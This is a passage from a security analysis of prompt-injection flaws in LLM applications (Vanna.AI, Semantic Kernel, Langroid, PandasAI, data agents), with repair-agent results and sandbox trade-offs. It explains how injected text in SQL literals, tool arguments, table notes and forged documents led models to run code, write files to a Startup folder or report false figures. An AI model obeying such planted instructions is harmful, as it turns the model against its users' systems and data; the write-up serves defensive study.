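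Ma and colleagues gave this flaw to an automated repair agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software. The agent wrote a filter that searched the query for dangerous keywords, but it also rejected harmless queries in which "attach" was only a name, such as a column name. PandasAI's maintainers had made nearly the same mistake with "osmosis".

LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, a function that the application registers with the database engine. When SQLite prepares a query, it calls this function for each action the query involves, such as reading a column or attaching a file. The developers' function denies the attach action and allows ordinary reading. Queries can still read a column named "attach", because SQLite classifies that action as a read. Rewording the command doesn't help an attacker, because SQLite must recognise the attach action to perform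 it.

The filter and the authorizer both check a query before it runs. The authorizer is better because it checks SQLite's own interpretation of the query, while the filter relies on a guess about how SQLite will interpret the text. The developer still has to choose the right actions to deny, and a query that reads the payroll will succeed if reading is allowed. In other database engines, a read-only account can do a similar job.

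A Python application can also register an audit hook, which Python calls before certain sensitive operations, such as opening a file. But the generated code runs in the same process as the hook and may be able to interfere with it, and Liu and colleagues list bypassing audit hooks among their effective techniques. SQLite can enforce a rule on SQL because a query can't rewrite the engine that runs it. For Python, the equivalent limit has to come from outside the process, in practice from the operating system, a container or a virtual machine.

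### How automated repair agents fared

CVE-2024-12911 was one case in a larger experiment. Ma and colleagues assembled LiLCVE, a collection of flaws in LLM software that includes 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit only through a language model's actions. They combined five repair agents with four models and asked each of the 20 configurations to fix these vulnerabilities. Two of the agents work only on Python, so they attempted 35 of the 41.

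Each agent received a description of the flaw with any information about the real fix removed. The researchers then ran two sets of tests on its patch. The security tests started from the published proof of concept and added variants, so that a patch that blocked only the original example would fail. The researchers kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the developers' repaired version. In these tests they replayed fixed malicious outputs, as NVIDIA's stub did, rather than using a live model, because they wanted to know whether the software would be safe once a model had produced such output. The functionality tests checked that the software still worked normally.

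A repair counted as successful only if the software built correctly and passed every test of both kinds. On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. The best configuration, the OpenHands agent with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41, and the two weakest repaired three each. The totals below are from the paper's tables and cover all the attempts.

| Outcome | Attempts |
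|---|---|
| The patch passed both sets of tests. | 201 |
| The software still worked, but some attacks did too. | 219 |
| The patch stopped the attacks but broke normal functions. | 120 |
| The patch met neither goal or did not build. | 130 |
| The agent produced no usable patch. | 102 |
| **Total** | **772** |

Of the 469 failed attempts that produced a patch, 339 (72.3%) met exactly one of the two goals. In their summary, Ma and colleagues apply this percentage to all generated patches, but their table counts only failures. The share is about half when successful patches are included.

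The agents did worst on flaws where the model's output was a query or action, or text for display. No configuration fixed more than two of the seven query flaws, the group that contains CVE-2024-12911. Flaws in which the application ran generated code or expressions were easier to fix, and the best configuration fixed 15 of 20. Ma and colleagues suggest that an agent can tell where to make the repair from a call to `exec` or `eval`, whereas a query can be dangerous or harmless depending on its content.

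Another failed repair involved software that displayed web content written by a model. The agent's patch cleaned the content at one point in the message-handling code, but a message in a slightly different format took another route and arrived uncleaned. The developers' own patch cleaned everything at the last step before display, which every message had to reach. This gives evaluators a practical reason to follow a trace to the sink before recommending where to put the repair.

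On the other 75 flaws in LiLCVE, which an attacker could exploit without a model's help, the same configurations averaged 36.6%. Whether the model's involvement explains the gap is less certain. Before adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities as for the others. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for every factor they considered, such as programming language and severity, the figure was 0.78, but they give no margin of error for it.

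The success rates also depend on the models. GPT-4o had the lowest score with every agent except Aider, and models newer than the four tested would probably do better. The two ways of failing seem more likely to persist, because people make the same mistakes. PandasAI's word list blocked a question about osmosis but let NVIDIA's later code through, so it would have failed both sets of tests.

### What a sandbox costs

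If sandboxes stop more than filters do, the main reason not to require them is that they may be impractical. In 2024, Liu and colleagues thought that conventional server sandboxes might no longer be practical for LLM frameworks, because their size makes an application harder to deploy and strict limits could break functions that users need. Their example of a significant loss of efficiency was Auto-GPT, an early agent that started a separate container for each piece of code. They also looked at Pyodide, which runs Python in the user's browser. It supports fewer libraries, and the first visit can be extremely slow because the browser may have to download a whole Python interpreter.

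NVIDIA argues that containment is "the only scalable solution" and that developers should treat it as a requirement. It bases this on PandasAI's filters, where each repair stopped the known attack but left others possible, whereas a sandbox limits the damage even from attacks nobody has thought of yet. NVIDIA accepts that containment adds operational overhead and considers the benefits far greater, but it gives no measurements and so doesn't answer the point Liu and colleagues raised.

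Liu and colleagues' own results weaken the doubt, though. Auto-GPT was the only one of the 11 frameworks they examined in which they found no vulnerability, and they credit its containers, although other researchers had earlier found a way to escape them. The paper's closing recommendations include isolating the process and using cloud sandboxes built for LLM applications, so their position is closer to NVIDIA's than the early remark suggests. They expect developers to balance security against speed and usefulness, while NVIDIA thinks security should almost always take priority.

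More recent figures favour NVIDIA. When Pigment's engineers started a fresh container for each request, they could wait more than 30 seconds for a new machine and another 8 to 12 seconds for it to download the software. They solved this by keeping idle placeholder containers running. When a request arrives, the system removes a placeholder to make room and replaces it in the background. Starting a sandbox then took one to two seconds on average, and a complete analysis took about 25 seconds, so most users would hardly notice the startup delay. Copying a small table into the sandbox added about half a second.

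Pigment still pays for the placeholders, but Blondel and colleagues don't say how much. The work also required engineers who already knew how to run containers at scale, though they went from a prototype to a production system in only a few weeks. A smaller team can rent a sandbox instead. Google Cloud's *Agent Engine Code Execution* advertises sandboxes that start and run code in under a second.

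The evidence supports the concern about lost functions more than the concern about speed. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Engine Code Execution* gives a fixed list of libraries and doesn't let users install their own. A company whose forecasts depend on an unlisted package would have to rewrite its forecasting code or build its own sandbox. Pigment's first production version could handle only a few thousand rows, which was enough for most uses but not for customers with hundreds of thousands. The engineers lifted that limit by having a trusted service fetch the data and push it into the sandbox, without giving the sandbox a network connection or credentials. This worked for 990,000 rows in less than a second.

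Sandboxes also differ in quality. NVIDIA's *Sandbox for code execution* warns that the default container in one of the company's projects is "not fully secure". A badly configured container can use as many resources as a good one while providing much less protection.

An extra second or two and a restricted set of packages seem acceptable for an application that strangers can use or that reads other people's data. The case for a sandbox is weaker for an analyst who works alone on her own tables, since having to install Docker might put her off using the library. This may be why PandasAI leaves the sandbox optional. The maintainers could still make the choice harder to miss by blocking generated code until the developer either supplies a sandbox or explicitly accepts the risk, as LangChain already does with its data-frame agent.

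## Vanna.AI: a second piece of generated code after the database query

A read-only account, or an authorizer like LlamaIndex's, limits what generated SQL can do inside the database but has no effect on code that runs elsewhere. Vanna.AI, a Python library for querying a database in ordinary language, had the model write SQL to fetch an answer and then Python to chart it. In 2024, researchers at JFrog, a software-security company, used the chart feature to run their own code on the machine hosting Vanna (CVE-2024-5565).

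According to JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), the researchers investigated Vanna because connecting a model to a database seemed likely to allow a disastrous SQL injection, in which an attacker's text changes what a query does. They had expected to find trouble in the SQL and were surprised by the chart code.

### One question, two model calls

Suppose a user asks Vanna for the top five countries by sales. The library's `ask` function sends the question to a model, along with background material retrieved to help it write accurate SQL. The model replies with a query, the database runs it, and Vanna receives a five-row table.

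After the database query answers the question, `ask` calls the model again to request Python code for a chart. The code uses Plotly, a charting library, and Vanna runs it with `exec`. Charts were on by default, according to JFrog's formal advisory, *JFSA-2024-001034449* (2024). A developer who wanted only the table therefore got the second model call and the `exec` unless they turned charts off.

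The second prompt contains the user's entire question, the SQL from the first call, and the names and data types of the columns in the result, but not the rows. SC Media's *Vanna AI prompt injection vulnerability enables RCE* reports that Vanna passes the query results on for chart creation. The finished chart code does receive the whole table when it runs, but the model that writes the code receives only the column names and types from the result. A hostile instruction in a column name could therefore reach the second call this way, but one in a cell would not.

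An attacker may be able to influence column names without changing the database. If a query returns a calculated value and doesn't name it, SQLite normally uses the text of the calculation as the column's name. Hostile text in the query can then appear twice in the second prompt, once in the SQL and again in the list of columns.

Vanna put the question and the SQL in the system message, which usually holds the developer's instructions, and put its own request for chart code in the user message. Model makers generally train models to give the system message more weight, so text from an untrusted user had the more authoritative position. Swapping the two might have made an attack harder, but the model would still have read both messages.

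### How the instruction got past the query

In an early attempt, JFrog's researchers told the model that its previous instructions were a joke and that it should laugh. The model followed the injected instruction and output laughter, which Vanna sent to SQLite as a query. The attempt ended with a syntax error because the reply wasn't valid SQL.

The researchers therefore needed a question that would produce valid SQL and also carry an instruction to the second call. SQL makes this easy because a query can simply return a fixed piece of text, as in this harmless example:

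`SELECT 'good morning'`

The query reads no table and returns only the two words. JFrog's researchers asked for a similar query in which the text was an instruction to start every answer with an extra line of Python. The database handled the text as a value to return, but Vanna then copied the query into the second prompt, where a model could treat the text as an instruction. The model returned chart code with the extra line at the top, and when `exec` ran the code, that line listed the files in the current folder.

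A stricter check on the query would probably have let this through. A read-only account permits the query because it changes nothing, and LlamaIndex's authorizer would also permit it because it attaches no file. Both controls restrict only what SQL can do to the database.

The user's question also reached the second call directly, bypassing any check on the query. JFrog says an attacker needs only one of the two routes, but its prompt used both, so the demonstration doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone. An evaluator can test each route separately by calling the chart function directly, first with the hostile query and no question, which Vanna's code allows, and then with the hostile question and an ordinary query. If the question alone is enough, inspecting the text inside queries won't fix the flaw.

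Vanna's prompt templates did little to stop the attack. The first contains five guidelines for writing a valid and relevant query, and JFrog found few prohibitions among them. The second instructs the model to respond with Python code and no explanations. JFrog's instruction only added a line of Python, so the model could follow both it and the template.

### Where the chart code ran

The `exec` call ran the code in Vanna's own Python process. Developers can offer Vanna through a notebook, a web application or a Slack bot, and the risk depends on which they choose. A private notebook adds little risk, but anyone who can message a Slack bot may be able to run code on the company's server.

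Vanna gave the chart code the table and two Plotly modules, but the `exec` call also gave it every global name in the library's file. JFrog's extra line used Python's `os` module without importing it, presumably because Vanna had already imported it. Passing fewer names wouldn't have reliably fixed this, since the code could have imported the module itself. The code also went through a function with "sanitize" in its name before it ran, but the function didn't remove JFrog's line. Reviewers should check what such a function does before they count it as a control.

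Restricting the database account still helps against this kind of attack. If hostile Python takes over Vanna's database connection, a read-only account stops it from changing records through that connection, but not from reading files on the server or contacting an outside address.

### Listing the calls and sinks before testing

Reviewers should list every model call and every execution sink before they write any attack prompts. Otherwise, a tester who thinks of Vanna only as a query tool might try to make it delete a table, see the database refuse, and report that the application is safe without testing the code generated after the query. Vanna's *Hardening Guide* provides most of this list, because it names the five functions that the built-in web application calls for each question. The table adds what each function receives and which limits apply.

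| Function | What it receives | Role | Limit on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `generate_sql` | The question and retrieved background | First model call | The prompt template |
| `is_sql_valid` | The SQL | Check on the query | The developer can replace it with a stricter check. |
| `run_sql` | The SQL | Execution sink (the database) | The permissions of the database account |
| `generate_plotly_code` | The question, the SQL, and the column names and types | Second model call | The prompt template |
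| `get_plotly_figure` | The chart code and the full table | Execution sink (Python's `exec`) | No sandbox by default |

The only check in the list comes before the first sink. A reviewer can see, without running anything, that there is none between the second model call and the second sink.

To build a list like this, a reviewer can search the program for every function that sends text to a model and every function that runs text as code. Vanna sends the chart request through a function called `submit_prompt`, so other uses of that name are an obvious place to look. For each model call, the reviewer records every piece of text in the prompt and who can influence it. For each function that runs code, the reviewer records which model call supplies the code and which account runs it. The list should include features that are on by default, even if nobody at the company uses them.

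The easiest connection to miss is one model call feeding another. JFrog's instruction got from the SQL to the chart code because the query was copied into a prompt, a step that can look harmless because it runs nothing. In an application with more calls, each pair needs the same check. For example, the first prompt in Vanna lets the model write an intermediate query to find the distinct values in a column. If an application then shows those values to a model, text from individual cells can reach the model by a new route.

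JFrog's original suspicion about the SQL also proved reasonable. GCVE's *Arbitrary File Write by Prompt Injection via DuckDB SQL in vanna-ai/vanna* (2024) records a separate flaw, CVE-2024-5827, which an attacker could exploit through the query. DuckDB is a database engine that runs inside the application's process, and its SQL can write files. A team that tested only the chart would have missed this flaw.

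### Isolated and integrated prompt injection

JFrog uses the Vanna case to distinguish isolated from integrated prompt injection. In an isolated injection, the model is not connected to any system that can act on its output, so an attacker might get false or forbidden text, but the damage is limited to that text. In an integrated injection, the application links the model directly to command execution or decision-making.

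Whether a prompt injection is isolated or integrated depends on the application, so the same prompt can be either. JFrog's request for a laugh would have been an isolated injection in a plain chatbot. Vanna sent the laugh straight to a database engine, so the injection was already integrated, though a syntax error made it harmless. A useful report states this classification and also whether the injection is direct or indirect, which is a separate distinction.

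In *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, Reiner (2024), a researcher at the security company CyberArk, similarly argues that since a model can't run code itself, evaluators should ask whether its connections to other software are vulnerable. Vanna is one of the cases Reiner gives.

JFrog's distinction helps in deciding which applications to test first, but it is too coarse to measure severity. A model that picks one of five fixed chart types and a model whose Python goes to `exec` are both connected to an action, but the second gives an attacker far more power. An application labeled isolated can still be risky, because a person may copy a chatbot's code into a terminal, or a web page may run a script contained in the reply. JFrog describes the risk in isolated cases only as significantly reduced. The label can also go out of date whenever a developer adds a feature, so the inventory needs to be checked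 again after each release.

### Two discoveries of the same flaw

Tong Liu, a PhD student at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found the flaw independently and reported it through Huntr, a service that pays researchers for finding vulnerabilities. Liu was also first author on the study of attacks on 51 LLM applications. JFrog had published its advisory on 31 May 2024. GCVE's *Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection in vanna-ai/vanna* (2024) shows that Huntr reserved a second identifier, CVE-2024-5826, on 10 June and published it on 27 June, the day JFrog's full account appeared. The catalogue therefore lists one flaw twice, which can inflate counts of vulnerabilities.

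The two entries' descriptions suggest different repairs. NVD's *CVE-2024-5565* emphasises that an attacker can alter the prompt, which might lead a developer to rewrite the prompt. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-562* (2026), a later notice about Liu's entry, gives the root cause as the lack of a sandbox for generated code. The second description is more useful because a sandbox's protection doesn't depend on the prompt's wording.

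### The developers' response and the current default

Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog's report by adding the *Hardening Guide*, in which the developers explain that the default settings are meant for setting up a personal tool quickly. They advise anyone who opens Vanna to other users to add a login, since the starter interfaces have none, and to use a database account with limited permissions. They also recommend running the chart code in a sandbox.

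The guide also offers a simpler option, which is to replace `generate_plotly_code` with a version that returns an empty string. Vanna then draws a standard chart by fixed rules. This is probably the best repair for many applications, because it takes a few lines and leaves no model-written Python to run. A standard chart is enough for a ranking of five countries. But developers who didn't find the guide and act on it kept the dangerous default.

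Version 2.0.0, dated 19 November 2025 (*Vanna 2.0.0*, 2025), was a complete rewrite. Vanna's *Migration Guide* explains that an agent with separate tools replaced direct calls to `ask`. *Chat with your SQLite database using Anthropic*, a sample set-up for the new version, registers tools for running SQL, drawing charts and remembering past answers, but none for running Python.

According to *Built-in Tools*, the new chart tool accepts a file name, a chart type, column names and a title. If so, the model now only fills in settings for a predefined function, which is the design NVIDIA's red team recommends. However, a language model generated *Built-in Tools*, and a notice on the page warns of possible errors, so reviewers should confirm this in the source code.

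Developers can still add tools that run Python files and install packages, and the same page advises restricting these to administrators or trusted users. However, the sample set-up recognises an administrator by an email address stored in a browser cookie, which users can edit. If a company copied this login and restricted the Python tool to administrators, any user could still get access to it.

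The rewritten package also included the old code, in a folder named `legacy`. In March 2026, a researcher using the name Goku reported in *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution* (2026) that hostile prompts could still put operating-system commands into Plotly code passed to `exec`. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4511* (2026) lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 as affected and records that Vanna's developers didn't respond to early contact. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4513* (2026) covers an SQL injection flaw in the old `ask` function and also records no response from the developers.

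Applications that moved to version 2 may therefore still contain the flaw from 2024. Vanna's developers provide an adapter that connects an existing application to the new agent. Their list of what it makes available includes SQL and memory functions but not the old chart function, so an application that works only through the adapter may avoid the problem, but one that still calls the old `ask` with charts turned on does not. According to *Vanna 2.0*, the project's own page, the owner archived the code as read-only on 29 March 2026, eight days after the two new CVEs appeared. A fix from the project is therefore unlikely, but application developers can turn charts off or replace the chart function in their own code.

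## Semantic Kernel and Langroid: model-written arguments that run as code

A design in which the model only fills in settings for a predefined function, as in Vanna's new chart tool, is safe only if the function treats those settings as plain values. A search feature in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents, instead inserted a value from the model, such as a city name, into a line of Python and ran that line.

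### From a hotel search to code on the host

Microsoft's security researchers demonstrated this flaw, CVE-2026-26030, on a small agent that finds hotels. The agent keeps its records in Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store, which ranks them by how closely their meaning matches a question. The model searches the store by calling `search_hotels` with a city.

If a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the function and sets `city` to "Paris". The framework then discards hotels in other cities and ranks the rest. To decide which hotels to discard, it wrote this line around the model's value:

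`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

A lambda is a small function without a name. This one takes a hotel's record and checks whether its city is Paris. The framework built the line as text and passed it to `eval`.

Only the quotation marks separated the model's value from the code around it. A search for hotels in the Italian city of L'Aquila would have failed, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early and Python tries to read "Aquila" as code. An attacker could exploit this by getting the model to pass a value that closes the quotation and continues with Python code. Microsoft's researchers opened the calculator on the machine running their agent with a single prompt.

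A name with an apostrophe is a good, harmless test for any tool argument. If it causes a syntax error, something is probably parsing the value as code or a query. The lack of an error is much weaker evidence that the value is treated as plain data, because the program may not show its errors to the user.

The filter was code because Microsoft (2025) had introduced lambda filters as a convenience for developers. A developer could combine several conditions, such as a category and a minimum score, and the code editor would catch mistakes. This is reasonable when the developer writes the whole filter, but the search plugin used the same format for values that came from the model.

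A developer building a hotel finder could easily have missed the problem, because their own code would contain a search function with a city parameter and no call to `eval`. An evaluator listing execution sinks therefore has to search an application's imported frameworks as well as its own code.

### How the attack got past the filter check

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated hostile filters, so the framework parsed each filter into a syntax tree before evaluating it, rejected anything other than a lambda, and checked for dangerous names. It then ran the filter without Python's built-in functions, such as `open`.

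This check was more careful than PandasAI's list of banned words, but every part of it had a gap. The rule about lambdas restricted only the outer form of the code, and a lambda can contain almost any expression. The list of names omitted several that the researchers used. Removing the built-in functions didn't stop the attack, which started from an ordinary Python value. Every such value is linked to its type, and code can follow links between types until it reaches one that loads modules. The check also didn't cover another notation for accessing an object's attributes, though the researchers didn't need it.

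Microsoft's *GitHub* (2026), the notice in the company's list of security updates, warns about a different attack route, through applications that let users submit filter strings over a network. It doesn't mention prompt injection, which an attacker can use to make the model write the hostile value. A team reading the notice might therefore not realize that the flaw can affect an application whose users have only a chat box. Both routes pass the value to the same `eval`, so an evaluator should test each one that the application offers.

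MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) advises, as a workaround, against using the in-memory store in production. But Microsoft recommends the store in its documentation for fast in-memory operations as well as prototypes, so some developers had good reason to use it in production.

### What the Semantic Kernel repair left in place

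Microsoft's researchers describe a repair with four restrictions. Semantic Kernel now accepts only listed kinds of syntax, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and only listed function calls. It also blocks attributes that lead into Python's type system, and the only standalone name it allows in a filter is that of the record being tested. The two allowlists are the biggest improvement because the framework now rejects anything its developers did not anticipate.

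GCVE's *GHSA-xjw9-4gw8-4rqx* (2026) and the security company Miggo describe the repair more narrowly, mentioning only the blocked attributes. The other restrictions may have come earlier. NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, records that version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores. The note doesn't explain this, but it could mean a switch from listing what is forbidden to listing what is allowed. If so, the switch wasn't enough by itself, because the flaw remained until version 1.39.4.

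An undated copy of Microsoft's code contains another change, probably the most important one for the hotel finder. The framework now formats the model's value with Python's `repr` function, which adds suitable quotation marks and escapes any characters that would end the text early. The city name L'Aquila and an attacker's attempt to close the quotation both stay inside the quoted text. This change doesn't help an application that accepts whole filters from its users. That application still depends on the four restrictions.

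The framework still turns the filter into text and evaluates it, so Microsoft narrowed the evaluation without removing it. A simple match doesn't need evaluation at all. A program can compare the two values directly:

`record.city == value`

Here `value` is a variable, and Python compares its contents without running them as code. Semantic Kernel lets developers replace the default filter function, and its search options accept a function in place of text, so application developers can probably make this change without waiting for Microsoft.

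### Langroid's calculation field

CVE-2025-46725 is a flaw in Langroid, another Python framework for building LLM applications. The field that held the model's value was supposed to contain code, so quoting the value would not have fixed the flaw.

Langroid's `LanceDocChatAgent` has the model write a query plan with several fields. One of them, `dataframe_calc`, holds a calculation on a table. If a user asked for average sales, a harmless value might be:

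`df["sales"].mean()`

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), `compute_from_docs()` passed this expression to pandas' `eval()`. An attacker who could influence the plan might therefore run commands on the host.

A city and a calculation look similar in a tool call because both are short text in named fields, but they need different fixes. If Langroid quoted the calculation, the user would get the formula back instead of the average. Langroid's developers could restrict which expressions the field accepts, run the expressions in a sandbox, or replace the field with a choice of column and a choice of operation. The last option avoids evaluating expressions but limits what users can ask.

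Langroid's developers chose to restrict the expressions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) explains that version 0.53.15 sanitises the input "to tackle the most common attack vectors" and that the developers added warnings to the documentation. Less common attacks may therefore still work. OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) records the same flaw, and the same kind of repair, in Langroid's `TableChatAgent`.

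Attackers could later get past the `TableChatAgent` filter. OSV's *Langroid has WAF Bypass Leading to RCE in TableChatAgent* attributes this partly to a function that returned `False` instead of raising an error when it found an invalid value. The filter also failed to block some of Python's internal attributes, which let an attacker get from permitted table operations to `eval`. Langroid's developers fixed this in version 0.59.32. OSV's entry covers only `TableChatAgent`, so it is unclear whether `LanceDocChatAgent` had the same flaw, and users of either agent would be safer with the later version.

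A test that calls only the checking function would have missed the mistake with `False`, because that function correctly identified the bad value. The test has to call the whole tool and confirm that the evaluation doesn't happen.

Ma and colleagues use the `LanceDocChatAgent` flaw as their opening example of an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability. They separate flaws in generated code or expressions from flaws in which the model selects a tool or writes its arguments. Semantic Kernel's search flaw, which is too recent for their collection, would fit both categories. An evaluator who filed it under tool arguments might not think to look for an `eval`.

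### A file-transfer function beside the sandbox

Semantic Kernel also has a plugin, `SessionsPythonPlugin`, designed to run any Python the model writes. It runs the code in isolated sandboxes, as NVIDIA recommends. The sandboxes are in Microsoft's cloud, each with its own file system, and the generated code can't reach the machine where the agent runs.

Users still need to move files into and out of the sandbox, for example to upload a sales table and download the finished chart. The plugin has helper functions for this, and they run on the host.

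In the .NET version, the developers had accidentally marked the download function with `[KernelFunction]`, which offers a function to the model as a tool. The model could therefore set `localFilePath`, the path on the host where the function saved the file, without any check. This vulnerability is CVE-2026-25592. Microsoft's researchers describe an attack in which an injected prompt makes the model create a script in the sandbox and then download it to the host's Windows Startup folder. The script runs on the host the next time a user signs in.

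The sandbox works correctly throughout this attack. The script gets out because the host, at the model's request, fetches it from the sandbox and saves it. The sandbox would therefore have passed a test that only ran hostile code inside it.

The trace therefore needs a branch for every helper that moves anything into or out of the sandbox. For each helper, the evaluator should record which machine it runs on, whether the model can call it, who chooses each argument, and which files the helper's account can read or change. The same applies to systems with no known flaw of this kind, such as Pigment's, where a trusted service fetches customers' data and pushes it into a sandbox.

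The Python and .NET functions for uploading files to the sandbox were also unsafe. They accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could make the agent copy a file of passwords into the sandbox. If the attacker was the user, the agent could then print the contents in its answer, even with the sandbox's network connection blocked.

Microsoft removed the `[KernelFunction]` label from the download function, so the model can no longer call it. Microsoft also added a path check for applications that call the function from their own code. The check works out the full path before comparing it with a list of permitted folders, because a path that seems to start in a permitted folder can contain steps that lead out of it. The similar protection for uploads is opt-in, so a reviewer should confirm that it is turned on.

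For developers who can't upgrade, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) recommends a function invocation filter, which is code that inspects each tool call before it runs. The filter should reject any upload or download whose host path is not on an approved list.

The published descriptions disagree about who needs to act. Microsoft's researchers say any agent on an older .NET version is vulnerable, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) limits the impact to applications that use the plugin. OSV also lists the Python package before version 1.39.3 as affected, probably because of the upload function. Python users need 1.39.4 anyway because of the search flaw.

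All three attacks required some way to influence what the model read. The table gives the other conditions.

| Flaw | What else the attack needed | Affected versions | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26030 | A search plugin using the in-memory store and the default filter | Semantic Kernel for Python before 1.39.4 | The framework still evaluates filters but accepts far fewer expressions. |
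| CVE-2025-46725 | An application using `LanceDocChatAgent` | Langroid before 0.53.15 | Langroid still evaluates calculations, after sanitising them. |
| CVE-2026-25592 | `SessionsPythonPlugin`, and a host account able to write somewhere useful | Semantic Kernel for .NET before 1.71.0 | The model can no longer call the download function. |

Upgrading doesn't show whether someone has already used a flaw. Microsoft's researchers advise owners to search the host's records for the period between installing the vulnerable version and replacing it. The most useful evidence is the agent's process starting programs it shouldn't, such as a command shell.

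### Which part is a bug

Microsoft's researchers argue that in both Semantic Kernel attacks the model worked as intended, turning ordinary language into structured tool calls. They place the fault in the framework and its tools, which trusted the model's output. Early web applications had a similar flaw when they passed visitors' input straight into database queries. The researchers conclude that developers must treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

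The conclusion is right, but the heading is overstated. The researchers call the label on the download function accidental, and deleting it was enough to stop the attack. Database programmers have known for decades how to avoid the mistake with the unquoted city name. Both are ordinary bugs, although they are in Semantic Kernel rather than the model. The design itself does let an outsider's words end up in a tool's arguments. Even after the upgrade, an injected instruction can still make the hotel finder search the wrong city.

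The model also seems to be part of the explanation, since one that reliably ignored injected instructions would have stopped many of these attacks. But most developers can't change the model, so Microsoft's rule is more useful to them than criticism of how models work.

The rule doesn't cover an attack Microsoft (2026) later described, which targeted a development version of AutoGen Studio, a tool for building prototype agents. A browsing agent on the same computer opened a web page to summarise it, and a script in the page connected to one of AutoGen Studio's local services. The service trusted connections from its own machine, skipped the login check, and started whatever program the connection specified. The model only opened the page and never wrote the command, so a trace of the model's output would not have shown the command.

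Microsoft's developers fixed these bugs before the affected code appeared in a packaged release. They stopped the service from accepting commands in the connection address and applied the normal login check. The bugs were specific to AutoGen Studio, but many developers run an agent that reads untrusted pages on the same computer as local services that have more power than the agent needs. Microsoft recommends giving the browsing agent its own user account, container or virtual machine, and requiring a login for sensitive services even when only programs on the same computer can reach them.

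## Deployed data agents: attacks through questions and through data

A data agent is a program in which a language model plans an analysis, queries databases, runs code and uses each result to choose its next step. It usually combines several of the features that caused security problems in PandasAI, Vanna and Semantic Kernel. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang et al., June 2026) reports 3,075 attack tests on six data agents.

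### How six systems fared

Four of the systems are open source: DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The other two are commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery. Attackers posing as ordinary users could send a series of prompts, while outside contributors could write to some table fields or upload a file.

Wang and colleagues sorted the attacks by goal. Hijack attacks make an agent do something its policies forbid, such as running planted code or disclosing protected records. Mislead attacks give it false evidence, so it works normally but reports a figure the attacker chose. Drain attacks make it waste time or computing power on requests that break no rule.

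The team devised 14 techniques and had a language model generate 25 versions of each, using real table and column names from the target databases. They finalised all 350 attacks before running any, so they couldn't tune them to the results. A hijack attack succeeded if it had any unauthorised effect, a mislead attack succeeded if the answer came within 10% of the attacker's figure, and a drain attack succeeded if it used more than about five times the tokens or time of a normal request. The table gives success rates for each goal, averaged from the team's results for each technique.

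| System | Hijack | Mislead | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| DB-GPT | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepAnalyze | 23% | 71% | 41% |
| LAMBDA | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 1% | 57% | 55% |
| BigQuery agent | 14% | 60% | 9% |

DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, which kept attacks from reaching it, so the agent's low scores don't show that it is safe. BigQuery's figures cover only 11 techniques because its agent can't run Python.

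Databricks did best against hijacking, blocking all but one of 150 attempts, and it often cited the policy it was following. It did much worse against false documents. A document that contradicted the database succeeded in 80% of attempts on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery. A forged policy file that contradicted a different policy document succeeded in 80% and 88%, respectively. The team gave BigQuery the false document as plain text, so the test measured whether the agent believed the document but not whether it could have extracted the text from another format.

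Mislead attacks are hard to stop with the controls used against hostile code. An outsider might upload a memo falsely claiming that the sales table counts every Japanese order twice. The agent then halves Japan's sales before ranking the countries. The code it runs is harmless, so a filter or sandbox has nothing to block. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents record the source of each piece of evidence and follow explicit rules about which source takes priority.

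Drain attacks can do serious damage with a single query. In one test, LAMBDA tried to pair every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table that size, about 190 trillion pairs. It had no way to cancel the query and stopped responding for 30 minutes. A time limit enforced by the database would have ended the query much sooner.

### What the comparison says about defences

Most of the evidence on defences comes from differences between the systems, because Wang and colleagues didn't add defences one at a time and measure the effect of each. DB-GPT runs generated code in a Docker container. Planted code succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts there, but none of the 150 hijack attempts escaped the container to the host. On the other three open-source systems, between 3% and 9% of hijack attempts reached the host or files outside the permitted workspace. Some left scheduled tasks that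 would keep running the attacker's actions. The container gave DB-GPT no obvious advantage against misleading evidence or wasted work.

LAMBDA's inspection step catches malformed code but wasn't designed as a security check, and LAMBDA remained vulnerable to most of the attacks.

The team also ran DB-GPT with four different models and concluded that changing the model redistributes the risk without removing it. This is true but understates the improvement. Across all 14 techniques, the attack success rate fell by about half, from 36% with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 17% or 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. However, the success rate for planted SQL rose from 24% with DeepSeek to 44% with Sonnet and 48% with GPT-5.2, so a team that changes models needs to repeat its tests.

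The percentages for single techniques are rough because each comes from only 25 attempts. The commercial services also hid their internal steps, so the team could judge only outcomes there and couldn't measure how far a successful attack had spread.

### An honest question about a hostile table

Suppose a wholesaler lets its distributors fill in a shared sales table with a notes column. Someone at one distributor writes a note containing an instruction to fetch the wholesaler's customer contacts. Later, a sales manager asks the agent, "Which are the top 5 countries by sales?"

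The agent reads a few rows to learn what the columns contain, and the note enters the prompt along with the manager's question. If the model follows the note, it writes one query for the ranking and another for the contacts. The manager has permission to read both tables, so the database runs both queries. She sees the correct five countries and has no reason to suspect anything.

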